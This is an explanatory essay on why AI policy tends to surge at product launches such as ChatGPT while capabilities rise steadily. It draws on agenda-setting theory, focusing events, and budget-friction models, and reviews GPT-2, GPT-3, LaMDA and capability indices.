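# Product launches as triggers for AI policy while capabilities improve steadily

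## How steady change can produce sudden political attention

AI policy, the laws, executive orders, standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, is mostly recent. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance in North Carolina, puts the number of US state AI laws at one in 2016 and 131 in 2024. Much of the political interest behind such laws came in bursts, the best known after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The capability curve, a graph of what the best AI models can do over time, rose fairly steadily before and after that release. Many of the models that drew attention were on trend, meaning close to the level that earlier progress predicted for their date. The political reaction was abrupt by comparison, and it tended to come at product launches,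 the announcements or releases of AI models and services. Political scientists had studied the general form of this puzzle for nearly forty years before ChatGPT, in work on oil spills, air crashes, epidemics and government budgets.

### Streams, indicators and windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy to learn why some issues rise to the top of a government's agenda while others never do. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, explains this with a metaphor of three streams, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, sets out its current form. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government have worked out. The political stream holds whatever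 makes action attractive or unattractive at the time, such as the national mood, the party balance and the demands of interest groups. The streams develop at their own pace, and specialists often finish a proposal years before anyone in power recognises the problem it would solve.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that new policy can pass. Policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who work to get a prepared proposal adopted, try to connect all three before the window closes. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons that windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave their posts, or no single proposal emerges.

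The attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to pass the USA Patriot Act within weeks, but much of the law came from existing proposals. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that many of its provisions, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004.

Kingdon described two main ways officials come to notice a problem. The first is through an indicator, a statistic such as the unemployment rate or the number of road deaths. Indicators usually move slowly, and officials can watch one worsen for years without doing anything. Problems therefore often need what Kingdon called "a little push", which can come from the second way, a focusing event. This is a sudden, rare event that reveals actual or possible harm and draws public and official attention to a problem. In these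 terms, a measure of AI capabilities over time is an indicator, and a product launch could be a focusing event.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that scholars who apply Kingdon's framework use his terms without sharing his definitions. The framework is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since anyone who knows that a law passed can usually find a policy window for it. Researchers need a stricter definition of a focusing event to learn anything about product launches from the framework.

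### A product launch against Birkland's criteria

Kingdon defined focusing events loosely, including crises and disasters but also powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that researchers could check whether an event met it. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal possible future harm. The harm must be concentrated on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

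A company may improve a model over many months, but for everyone outside the company the improvement arrives suddenly, on launch day. The company chooses that day, however, and Birkland's 2019 paper adds that a focusing event lies outside the control of the main actors, who cannot plan it to gain an advantage. In this respect the launch of ChatGPT was more like a moon landing than an oil spill. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a media event, a staged and highly visible occasion that coordinates public attention.

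Companies release new AI models many times a year, but launches that introduce the general public to a new kind of ability are much less common.

Product launches fit the criterion of harm poorly, because a launch produces something many people like rather than visible damage such as the seabirds killed by an oil spill. A launch can still reveal possible harm. Someone who watches a program write a passable essay may start to think about cheating, fraud or their own job, but people draw different inferences from the same demonstration. Birkland describes how the nuclear industry defended itself after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The reactor partly melted down, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, and the industry argued to Congress that its layers of protection had worked. Oil companies could make no such argument after the tanker *Exxon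 Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and they became less willing to testify. An AI company is in an easier position than either industry, because the demonstration that worries some viewers also advertises its product. A warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that could persuade people that AI is dangerous, would meet the criterion of harm far better than a launch does.

The effects of a product launch are only partly concentrated. A launch has no location, and its effects spread thinly over whole economies, but it may hit particular communities of interest, such as illustrators or teachers, who can organise.

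An open release meets the criterion of simultaneous knowledge very well, because a minister and a schoolchild can try the same chatbot on the same evening. Only the developer has known about it for months. A release limited to selected users meets the criterion less well, because the chosen companies and agencies can use the model while everyone else reads about it.

An event can have strong political effects without meeting all of these criteria. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) applied them to the COVID-19 pandemic in *During Disaster*. They judged it rare but not sudden, plainly harmful, global rather than concentrated, and known to health officials before the public, so it was not a classic focusing event by Birkland's definition. Yet in their model of quarterly data from 1995 to 2020, an increase of about 1.7 million cases was associated with almost 70% more entries on emerging diseases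 in the *Congressional Record* and a rise of more than 300% in *New York Times* stories. The exact sizes deserve little weight because the data covered only nine months of the pandemic. Congress also passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020.

DeLeo and colleagues conclude from this that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. When an indicator climbs fast enough, people begin to treat the whole climb as a single event, and milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death attract more attention than the daily count. This seems to describe a major AI launch better than the comparison with a disaster does, because a launch gives people a name and a date for one point in the rise of AI capabilities.

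Kingdon had an even closer example, the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs in the United States. He thought such a symbol reinforces something people already vaguely sense and seldom brings an issue to political attention by itself. Birkland would now drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event. If a product launch works as the CAT scanner did, it needs existing public unease to draw attention, and an equally advanced product launched without that unease could pass almost unnoticed.

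Political attention also doesn't always lead to policy change. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention in the United States but often change little, partly because rival groups promote competing accounts of the cause. Even the COVID-19 laws consisted mostly of relief money and new flexibility for existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues found little in them that would prevent another pandemic.

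### Why institutions underreact and then overcorrect

Birkland's criteria describe the event that draws attention, but they do not explain why officials who could see an indicator rising did so little beforehand. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, attribute this to disproportionate information processing, in which people and institutions give most incoming signals too little weight and then give a few too much.

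Their argument begins by describing a proportionate response. Officials would follow many indicators, weight each by its relevance and reliability, add them up, and adjust policy by as much as the total had changed. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent influences, none of them dominant, tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. The officials' policy changes over the years would therefore form a bell curve too, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones.

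Jones and Baumgartner compared that prediction with the yearly percentage changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The real distribution has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails. Most categories barely changed from one year to the next, a few changed enormously, and moderate changes were rarer than in a bell curve. This shape is called leptokurtic, which means that its kurtosis, the usual measure of how fat the tails are, is above the normal distribution's value of 3. Other researchers have found similar shapes in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

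Steady change can produce sudden political attention partly because decision makers tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the rest until they can no longer ignore them. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this with five random series of 10,000 numbers each, none of them normally distributed. When they weighted the series equally, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to that of a bell curve. When they gave one series a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

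The other source is institutional friction, such as votes, vetoes, bargaining and anything else that makes decisions hard to reach. They simulated this over a million periods, each with a signal drawn at random from a bell curve. If the signal plus anything carried over from earlier periods exceeds a threshold C, the system responds at full strength. If the total stays below C, the system responds to only a fraction λ (lambda) of it, and the rest carries over into the next period. With λ at 1 there is no friction, and the responses have a kurtosis of 3, the same as the signals. With C at 3 and λ at 0.4, the kurtosis of the responses is about 371. The signals follow the same distribution in both cases, but friction turns them into long stretches of near inactivity and a few very large responses.

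A neglected issue can cross the threshold for political attention without any new information. Jones and Baumgartner mention the photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. Officials already had plenty of evidence of trouble there but had treated it as irrelevant until the photographs made it vivid. A chatbot that anyone can try may do the same for progress that was already visible in a table of test scores.

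The budget data are strong evidence about the general shape of policy change, but friction alone does not fully reproduce that shape. The distribution of real budget changes has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference to bandwagon effects and limits of attention, which their simulation left out. Some political scientists also reject the general picture and defend "thermostatic" models, in which policymakers respond more nearly in proportion to the information they receive. The method also needs hundreds of observations, and AI policy has too few prominent launches and major laws to plot a distribution. The theory therefore supplies a mechanism for AI policy, but the evidence has to come from the timing of particular cases.

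The simulation also differs from the AI case in that its signals can be positive or negative, so built-up pressure sometimes fades. The capability of the best AI models hardly ever falls, so whatever people have failed to notice about it remains and grows each month, which makes the AI case starker.

### Common knowledge

A launch can change what individuals notice and also what they think other people have noticed. It can turn a fact that each person knows privately into common knowledge, meaning that everyone sees that everyone else has seen it.

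Suppose a legislator follows AI test results and has been worried about AI for some time. A serious bill would take a year of work, and she needs colleagues, journalists and voters who will understand its purpose. As long as she believes that hardly anyone else is paying attention, she is right to spend the year on something else. Then a product comes out that her colleagues and their children use and every newspaper covers. She has learned nothing new about AI, but she now knows that many people would pay attention to a hearing.

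Birkland's criterion that officials and the public learn of an event simultaneously matters here because each group then knows that the other has heard. This explanation can be tested. If launches act mainly through common knowledge, hearings and bills should multiply after a launch while the private forecasts of well-informed people barely move. If launches act mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs, those forecasts should jump as well. Both can happen at once in different groups. Neither guarantees agreement on a remedy, since legislators can all know that everyone has seen the same chatbot and still disagree over whether it calls for a licence or a subsidy.

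### An illustration with numbers

The worked example below makes the threshold idea precise, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a month, and people keep their view of how capable AI is until the gap between actual and perceived capability, multiplied by visibility, reaches 10. They then revise their view to match actual capability, and the gap returns to zero. The attention threshold, the gap at which people revise their view and react, is therefore 10 divided by visibility. The threshold is 10 units when visibility is 1 and 40 units when visibility is 0.25, so the gap takes 10 months to reach it in the first case and 40 months in the second. If capability grows twice as fast, the waits fall to 5 and 20 months.

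| Growth per month | Visibility | Months between revisions | Size of each revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 1 | 10 | 10 units |
| 1 unit | 0.25 | 40 | 40 units |
| 2 units | 1 | 5 | 10 units |
| 2 units | 0.25 | 20 | 40 units |

In every row, perception moves in jumps even though capability grows steadily. Long neglect makes the eventual jump larger, and hidden models delay it. Under internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company without releasing it, visibility to outsiders may be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, outsiders never revise their view. Faster capability growth makes the jumps more frequent but no larger.

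In this example, a launch raises visibility. Suppose visibility has been 0.25 for the 30 months since people last revised their view of capability. The gap between their view and actual capability is now 30 units, and multiplying it by visibility gives 7.5, which is below the 10 needed for a reaction. Then a company turns the same technology into something anyone can use, and visibility rises to 1. The result is now 30, so people revise their view by 30 units in a month when capability rose by 1. They will probably attribute the whole difference to the new product. Once they have caught up, another launch that is on trend should attract little attention, because the gap it could reveal is small.

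The example is simplified. Real people revise their views only partway, or overshoot. The threshold may rise as they get used to launches, or fall once an issue has lobbyists and its own committee. The example also assumes that capability grew smoothly, which is the assumption most in need of checking. If some models were large leaps, the public's response would have jumped even if it were strictly proportional to capability, and no threshold would be needed to explain it.

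### Gradual takeoff and the time to respond

In discussions of AI's long-term course, "takeoff" means the transition from today's systems to very powerful ones. A gradual takeoff would pass through many visible intermediate steps over years rather than happen in one leap. People have long disagreed about whether this would give governments time to respond. Optimists argue that each intermediate system will show people what is coming, cause some manageable trouble and give institutions practice, so that rules can develop along with the technology. Doubters reply that years of warning help little if people don't react, and that the public may get used to each step as it comes.

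In the threshold example, visibility and the speed of growth have separate effects. Suppose that AI becomes seriously dangerous at 35 units above the starting point. With visibility at 1, people revise their view three times before then, at 10, 20 and 30 units. With visibility at 0.25, they don't revise it at all, because their first reaction would come at 40. Doubling the rate of growth changes neither count, but it halves the time between reactions and between the last reaction and the danger, so legislators can get less done after each one.

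The political response could therefore come too late even if takeoff is gradual, because the important steps might happen out of public view. Fast progress could still prompt a fair amount of political action if companies keep releasing their best models to the public. Even then, the response may be poor. Legislators who act late have to make large changes in a hurry, mostly using whatever proposals are ready. A product launch does no obvious harm by itself, so it gives them little guidance on which proposals to choose.

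## 2017 to 2022: capable models that drew little political notice

In the five years before ChatGPT, people who expected AI to become far more powerful disagreed about what would make the world respond, and some thought no event would do so in time. During the same years, OpenAI and Google built language models that impressed specialists but led to almost no new policy. Governments were paying more attention to AI, but mostly for other reasons.

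### The argument that there is no fire alarm

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known pessimistic argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

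Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five didn't react even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people hide their worry, look to the others for guidance, and see only calm faces.

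Most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky argues that people leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks that people who want to postpone work on the dangers of AGI until it is closer are waiting for a similar signal, and that none will come before AGI itself.

One reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. AI researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, which is a poor guide because work at the frontier always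 feels hard.

People can disagree about how much progress any particular AI achievement represents. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts have a worked-out view that new evidence could change. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group gave even odds that machines could do every occupation within 121 years, while another, asked about every task, gave even odds within 44 years. The first group had just answered questions about particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap.

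He calls his last step the law of continued failure. An institution that has ignored an obvious problem is unlikely to become competent after the next shock, because a competent one would have acted already.

Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He claimed that no sign will bring general agreement that AGI is near while there is still time to prepare. He did allow for public alarm, even a panic, but expected it to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film and focused on trivial dangers. A burst of political activity after a product launch would therefore not refute him on its own, although the researcher Matthew Barnett later used the events of 2023 to argue that Yudkowsky had been wrong.

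Chatbots learned to converse well long before there was any agreement that AGI had arrived, so one part of Yudkowsky's essay has aged badly. He assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI, and that this sign would therefore come too late to help.

### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who had led the survey and worked at the research group AI Impacts, agreed with Yudkowsky that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger. She disagreed that people need an alarm to overcome this fear, or that alarms reliably work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but people surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily followed a person in a vest who told them to leave.

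Grace thinks alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and in schools and dormitories an authority insists that everyone leave. They also give cautious people something to point to besides their own nerves. An AI model can do the same without convincing everybody at once, since it is easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary.

She expects concern about AI to grow the way concern about other risks has, as evidence accumulates and a few people accept some ridicule early on. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had been worried earlier. Biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, at the Asilomar conference in 1975. A handful of them had started the discussion, and other scientists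 opposed them until the end.

These cases show that people can act on ambiguous evidence, but both problems were easier to handle than AI. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals in spray cans, and the biologists at Asilomar were restricting their own experiments. Neither group had to hold back an industry that expected enormous profits.

Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. They decide which signal will send everyone outside before there is any smoke, when nobody is afraid of looking foolish. On that reasoning, a government could decide in advance which test result would require which action, and its response would then depend less on how people reacted to a launch.

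### The pandemic as a test case

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022) argued that even a harmful event, which might seem more persuasive than an impressive model, would probably not change the response to AI much. In early 2021 he had told people to treat the response to COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. If a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people could not bring about a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, he saw little hope of coordination on AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do such experiments, often with public money, whereas AI had huge commercial interests behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe was more abstract. By late 2022 there was no global ban on gain-of-function research, and the US government was still funding it.

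Soares considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only small and imprecise government action, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that the people giving good advice on pandemics may have been too junior, and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for the second reply but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Commenters on Soares's essay objected that one case proves little. They listed threats that governments had acted on, including the Y2K bug and the loose weapons of the former Soviet Union, which the United States paid to secure and dismantle under the Nunn–Lugar programme. A defender replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever had.

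The commenters' examples show that governments can respond sensibly to a warning, but in each case the remedy was fairly clear. Programmers, for instance, knew how to correct dates in old software. DeLeo and colleagues found that American COVID-19 laws did little to prevent another pandemic. This supports Soares's point about the quality of responses, but the number of laws shows that a shock can produce a great deal of legislation.

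### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the full version at first because it feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions of increasing size over nine months. The first had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

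Anyone with some programming skill could use the released versions of GPT-2. Four research institutions, among them Cornell University and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, got early access to larger versions. OpenAI's staff spoke about GPT-2 in Congress and at the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Several governments experimented with language models such as GPT-2 but made no rules for them in response.

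*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI hoped the delay would give society time to adapt. The delay also made GPT-2 a poor focusing event. In February officials heard that a model was dangerous but could not try it. By the time they could, OpenAI had spent nine months looking for misuse and had found very little. It had seen people discuss misusing the model on public forums, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to press coverage of the announcement, but those discussions had declined by mid-May. The staged release provoked some debate among researchers, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that others still recommended the method years later.

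Solaiman and colleagues also expected someone to build a public service for producing text at scale, and warned that easy interfaces let unskilled people misuse a technology. In June 2020, OpenAI itself launched a restricted service of this kind for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Developers could apply to connect their programs to it, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. In the summer of 2020, most other people knew GPT-3 only from articles and screenshots, if they had heard of it at all.

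Specialists could see the progress. AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that people struggled to tell some machine-written text from human writing, and that language models were improving faster than researchers could devise tests for them. Officials took no notable action over GPT-3, and it was not among the five AI ethics news topics that the survey listed as getting the most attention in 2020. The most closely related topic on that list was Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

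Limited access is one likely reason for the lack of political notice, but experts also disagreed about what such models meant. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, an essay written after ChatGPT, attributes the failure of several earlier warning shots to this kind of disagreement. Its author immediately took ChatGPT as a warning, after years of working out what a talking computer would imply about the future. This is one person's experience, but it fits Kingdon's view that an event achieves little unless people have prepared for it.

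### LaMDA and the Lemoine effect

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month. At the time only Google's staff and selected testers could talk to LaMDA, so the public had to judge the claim from a conversation that Lemoine had edited and published. In August Google began letting small groups of outsiders try limited demonstrations.

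The story got worldwide coverage, which GPT-3 had never had, but much of it ridiculed Lemoine or explained why he was wrong. No government did anything significant about it. Most experts rejected his claim, which left officials with no problem to solve, and people who might have been impressed by LaMDA's fluency had no chance to test it themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares later named a general pattern after Blake Lemoine in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because current technology doesn't justify it. When the technology improves, the concern is hard to raise again because people have learned not to take it seriously. Public ridicule creates common knowledge that a worry is embarrassing, which is almost the reverse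 of what Yudkowsky's fire alarm does.

Their main example is machine consciousness. Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a moment of great moral importance. When language models began to make such claims, Anthropic and OpenAI instructed later models not to say they were conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't think LaMDA was conscious, object that the companies suppressed the claims without addressing whether the models were conscious.

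GPT-2 may be a milder case of this effect. OpenAI had warned of misuse, found little misuse and released the model, which gave sceptics a precedent to cite against the next warning. But Yudkowsky and Soares apply the effect to all alarms over AI, and there is little evidence for that. Early worries about the ozone layer did not prevent later action. Ridicule of a claim about sentience need not affect worries about fraud or lost jobs, which people can check against their own experience.

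### What governments were already working on

AI was a growing political subject well before ChatGPT. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than thirty other countries and regions had followed by the end of 2020. In the United States, the AI Index counted mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports. The total for the 116th Congress (January 2019 to January 2021) was more than three times that for the 115th. The later count included 173 bills, some of which only touched on AI. Federal spending on AI contracts reached $1.8 billion in 2020, about six times the 2015 level.

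State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). Many had bipartisan support, partly because neither party had a settled position on AI. This steady growth looks more like the gradual build-up Grace described than Yudkowsky's room of people ignoring the smoke. But legislators were mostly concerned with narrower issues than AGI, such as insurance pricing and automated vehicles.

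Federal officials had different priorities from the people who feared AGI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategy documents (about 2,300 pages) that the US government had collected as its key AI documents for 2016 to 2020. The most frequently mentioned problem was how to realise AI's benefits. Workforce skills, the performance of AI systems and security also ranked high, and the top four problems made up 44% of all mentions. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (making AI pursue human values) together made up about 16%.

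Schiff also counted focusing events, using a looser definition than Birkland's that includes technical advances and victories in games. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were economic, technical or geopolitical. The documents rarely mentioned scandals, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Officials were aware of progress in AI, but they mostly discussed it as something to encourage and a contest to win. Schiff coded all the documents alone, so the figures are a rough guide to official thinking. They also provide little evidence about legislators, because nearly all the documents came from the executive branch.

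The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. Because it regulated AI by its use, it had no obvious place for a model that could write text for many different purposes. EU governments had begun to discuss such general-purpose systems by late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

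The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. It set out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the right to a human alternative, but had no legal force. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed binding restrictions on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This limited the computing power available to Chinese developers of large models. The department justified the restrictions by citing China's military use of advanced computing, and no product launch had prompted them.

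## ChatGPT and GPT-4: what was new and what was on trend

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. Anyone could use the chatbot for free. OpenAI (2022) described it as a research preview, meant to gather feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI had made it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an updated line of GPT-3, that had finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Whether politicians then reacted to a leap in technology or to a better presentation of older technology depends on how much of each product was new.

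### An old model made conversational

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions. OpenAI corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used an algorithm to adjust the chatbot to favour replies that the second model scored highly.

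OpenAI had already used this method for InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022 to follow written instructions. For ChatGPT it added new conversations to the training data and converted the older data into dialogue. The announcement compared the two models' answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT noted that he had died in 1506 and then answered hypothetically.

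Outside developers could already use GPT-3.5 models in their programs. Two days before ChatGPT's launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI announced another model for developers, text-davinci-003, which it had also trained with human feedback. The two models were closely related, but only ChatGPT, which was open to the general public, became famous. The comparison is imperfect because text-davinci-003 lacked ChatGPT's training in dialogue, but it suggests that the audience and the interface mattered a great deal.

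The people who made ChatGPT also saw it as a modest advance on earlier models, according to Heaven's (2023) interviews with four of them in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said staff had seen the launch as a preview of a more polished version of two-year-old technology. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much on standard benchmarks, the sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been open to developers for almost a year.

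By the time of these interviews, OpenAI was selling access to ChatGPT and had commercial reasons to call it a breakthrough, which makes the modest account more believable. But the account also suited the company by supporting the team's decision to set no stricter safety standard for ChatGPT than for earlier models, on the grounds that it posed much the same risks as GPT-3.5.

### A million users in five days

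OpenAI badly underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a press report about a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it passed a million users within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch.

OpenAI had nearly shelved ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that early testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data and released the general one almost as a last resort. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists Heaven interviewed, remembered the private test as more encouraging, but the public response surprised him too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

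Most of what changed on November 30 was the product. Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT was open to anyone with a free account. Users could correct a disappointing answer in their next message instead of having to write a perfect request the first time. The results were easy to share, and Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling with screenshots. Free access was a spending decision more than a technical achievement. Altman put the computing cost at a few cents per conversation, and OpenAI was already heading for a loss of more than $500 million in 2022 on less than $30 million in revenue.

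Product and capability are hard to separate completely. Fedus said that the conversational data made a big difference, and Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted. A model that can interpret clumsy requests is more useful, even with the same knowledge, but its scores on exam-style benchmarks barely change. Still, in terms of the attention threshold, the launch raised visibility enormously and capability only a little.

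### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Schulman's remark about benchmarks applies to ChatGPT and closely related models. Comparing models over several years is harder, because a benchmark that is too hard for one generation of models is often too easy for the next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability.

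The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The ECI applies the same formula to a model's average score on a whole benchmark. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit all the known scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise in ability over time comes from the scores and isn't assumed by the method.

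Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks that are equally difficult, at 145.4 points, but differ in discrimination. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has 0.21. Take a model with an ability of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both:

- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, and σ(0.37) = 0.59, so the expected score is 59%.
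- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, and σ(0.97) = 0.72, so the expected score is 72%.

A model with an ability of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Ten more points of ability would add 20 percentage points to the WeirdML score and 47 to the ARC-AGI score, so the same improvement would look modest to someone who followed WeirdML and like a leap to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

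The scale of the index is partly a modelling choice. The formula depends only on the product a(θ − b), so doubling every a while halving every θ and b leaves the predictions unchanged, as does adding 100 to every θ and b. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, set the difficulty of one benchmark at 0 and its discrimination at 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, at 2.65. The published index instead fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points is not "15% better" than one with 130, just as a day of 23 °C is not 15% hotter than a day of 20 °C.

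That choice is harmless, since converting between the scales preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. It matters more that the formula assumes scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. A different S-shape might fit the data about as well while widening some gaps between models and narrowing others. The order of the models would mostly stay the same, so the index is good evidence that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was on trend, meaning that the gap between the two equalled a normal year's progress.

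Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's ability. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general scores. Understanding what a score means in practice requires looking at particular tests. GPT-4, which scored about 126 points overall, got 92% on a benchmark of school-level math word problems and 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school students, according to Epoch AI data.

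### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

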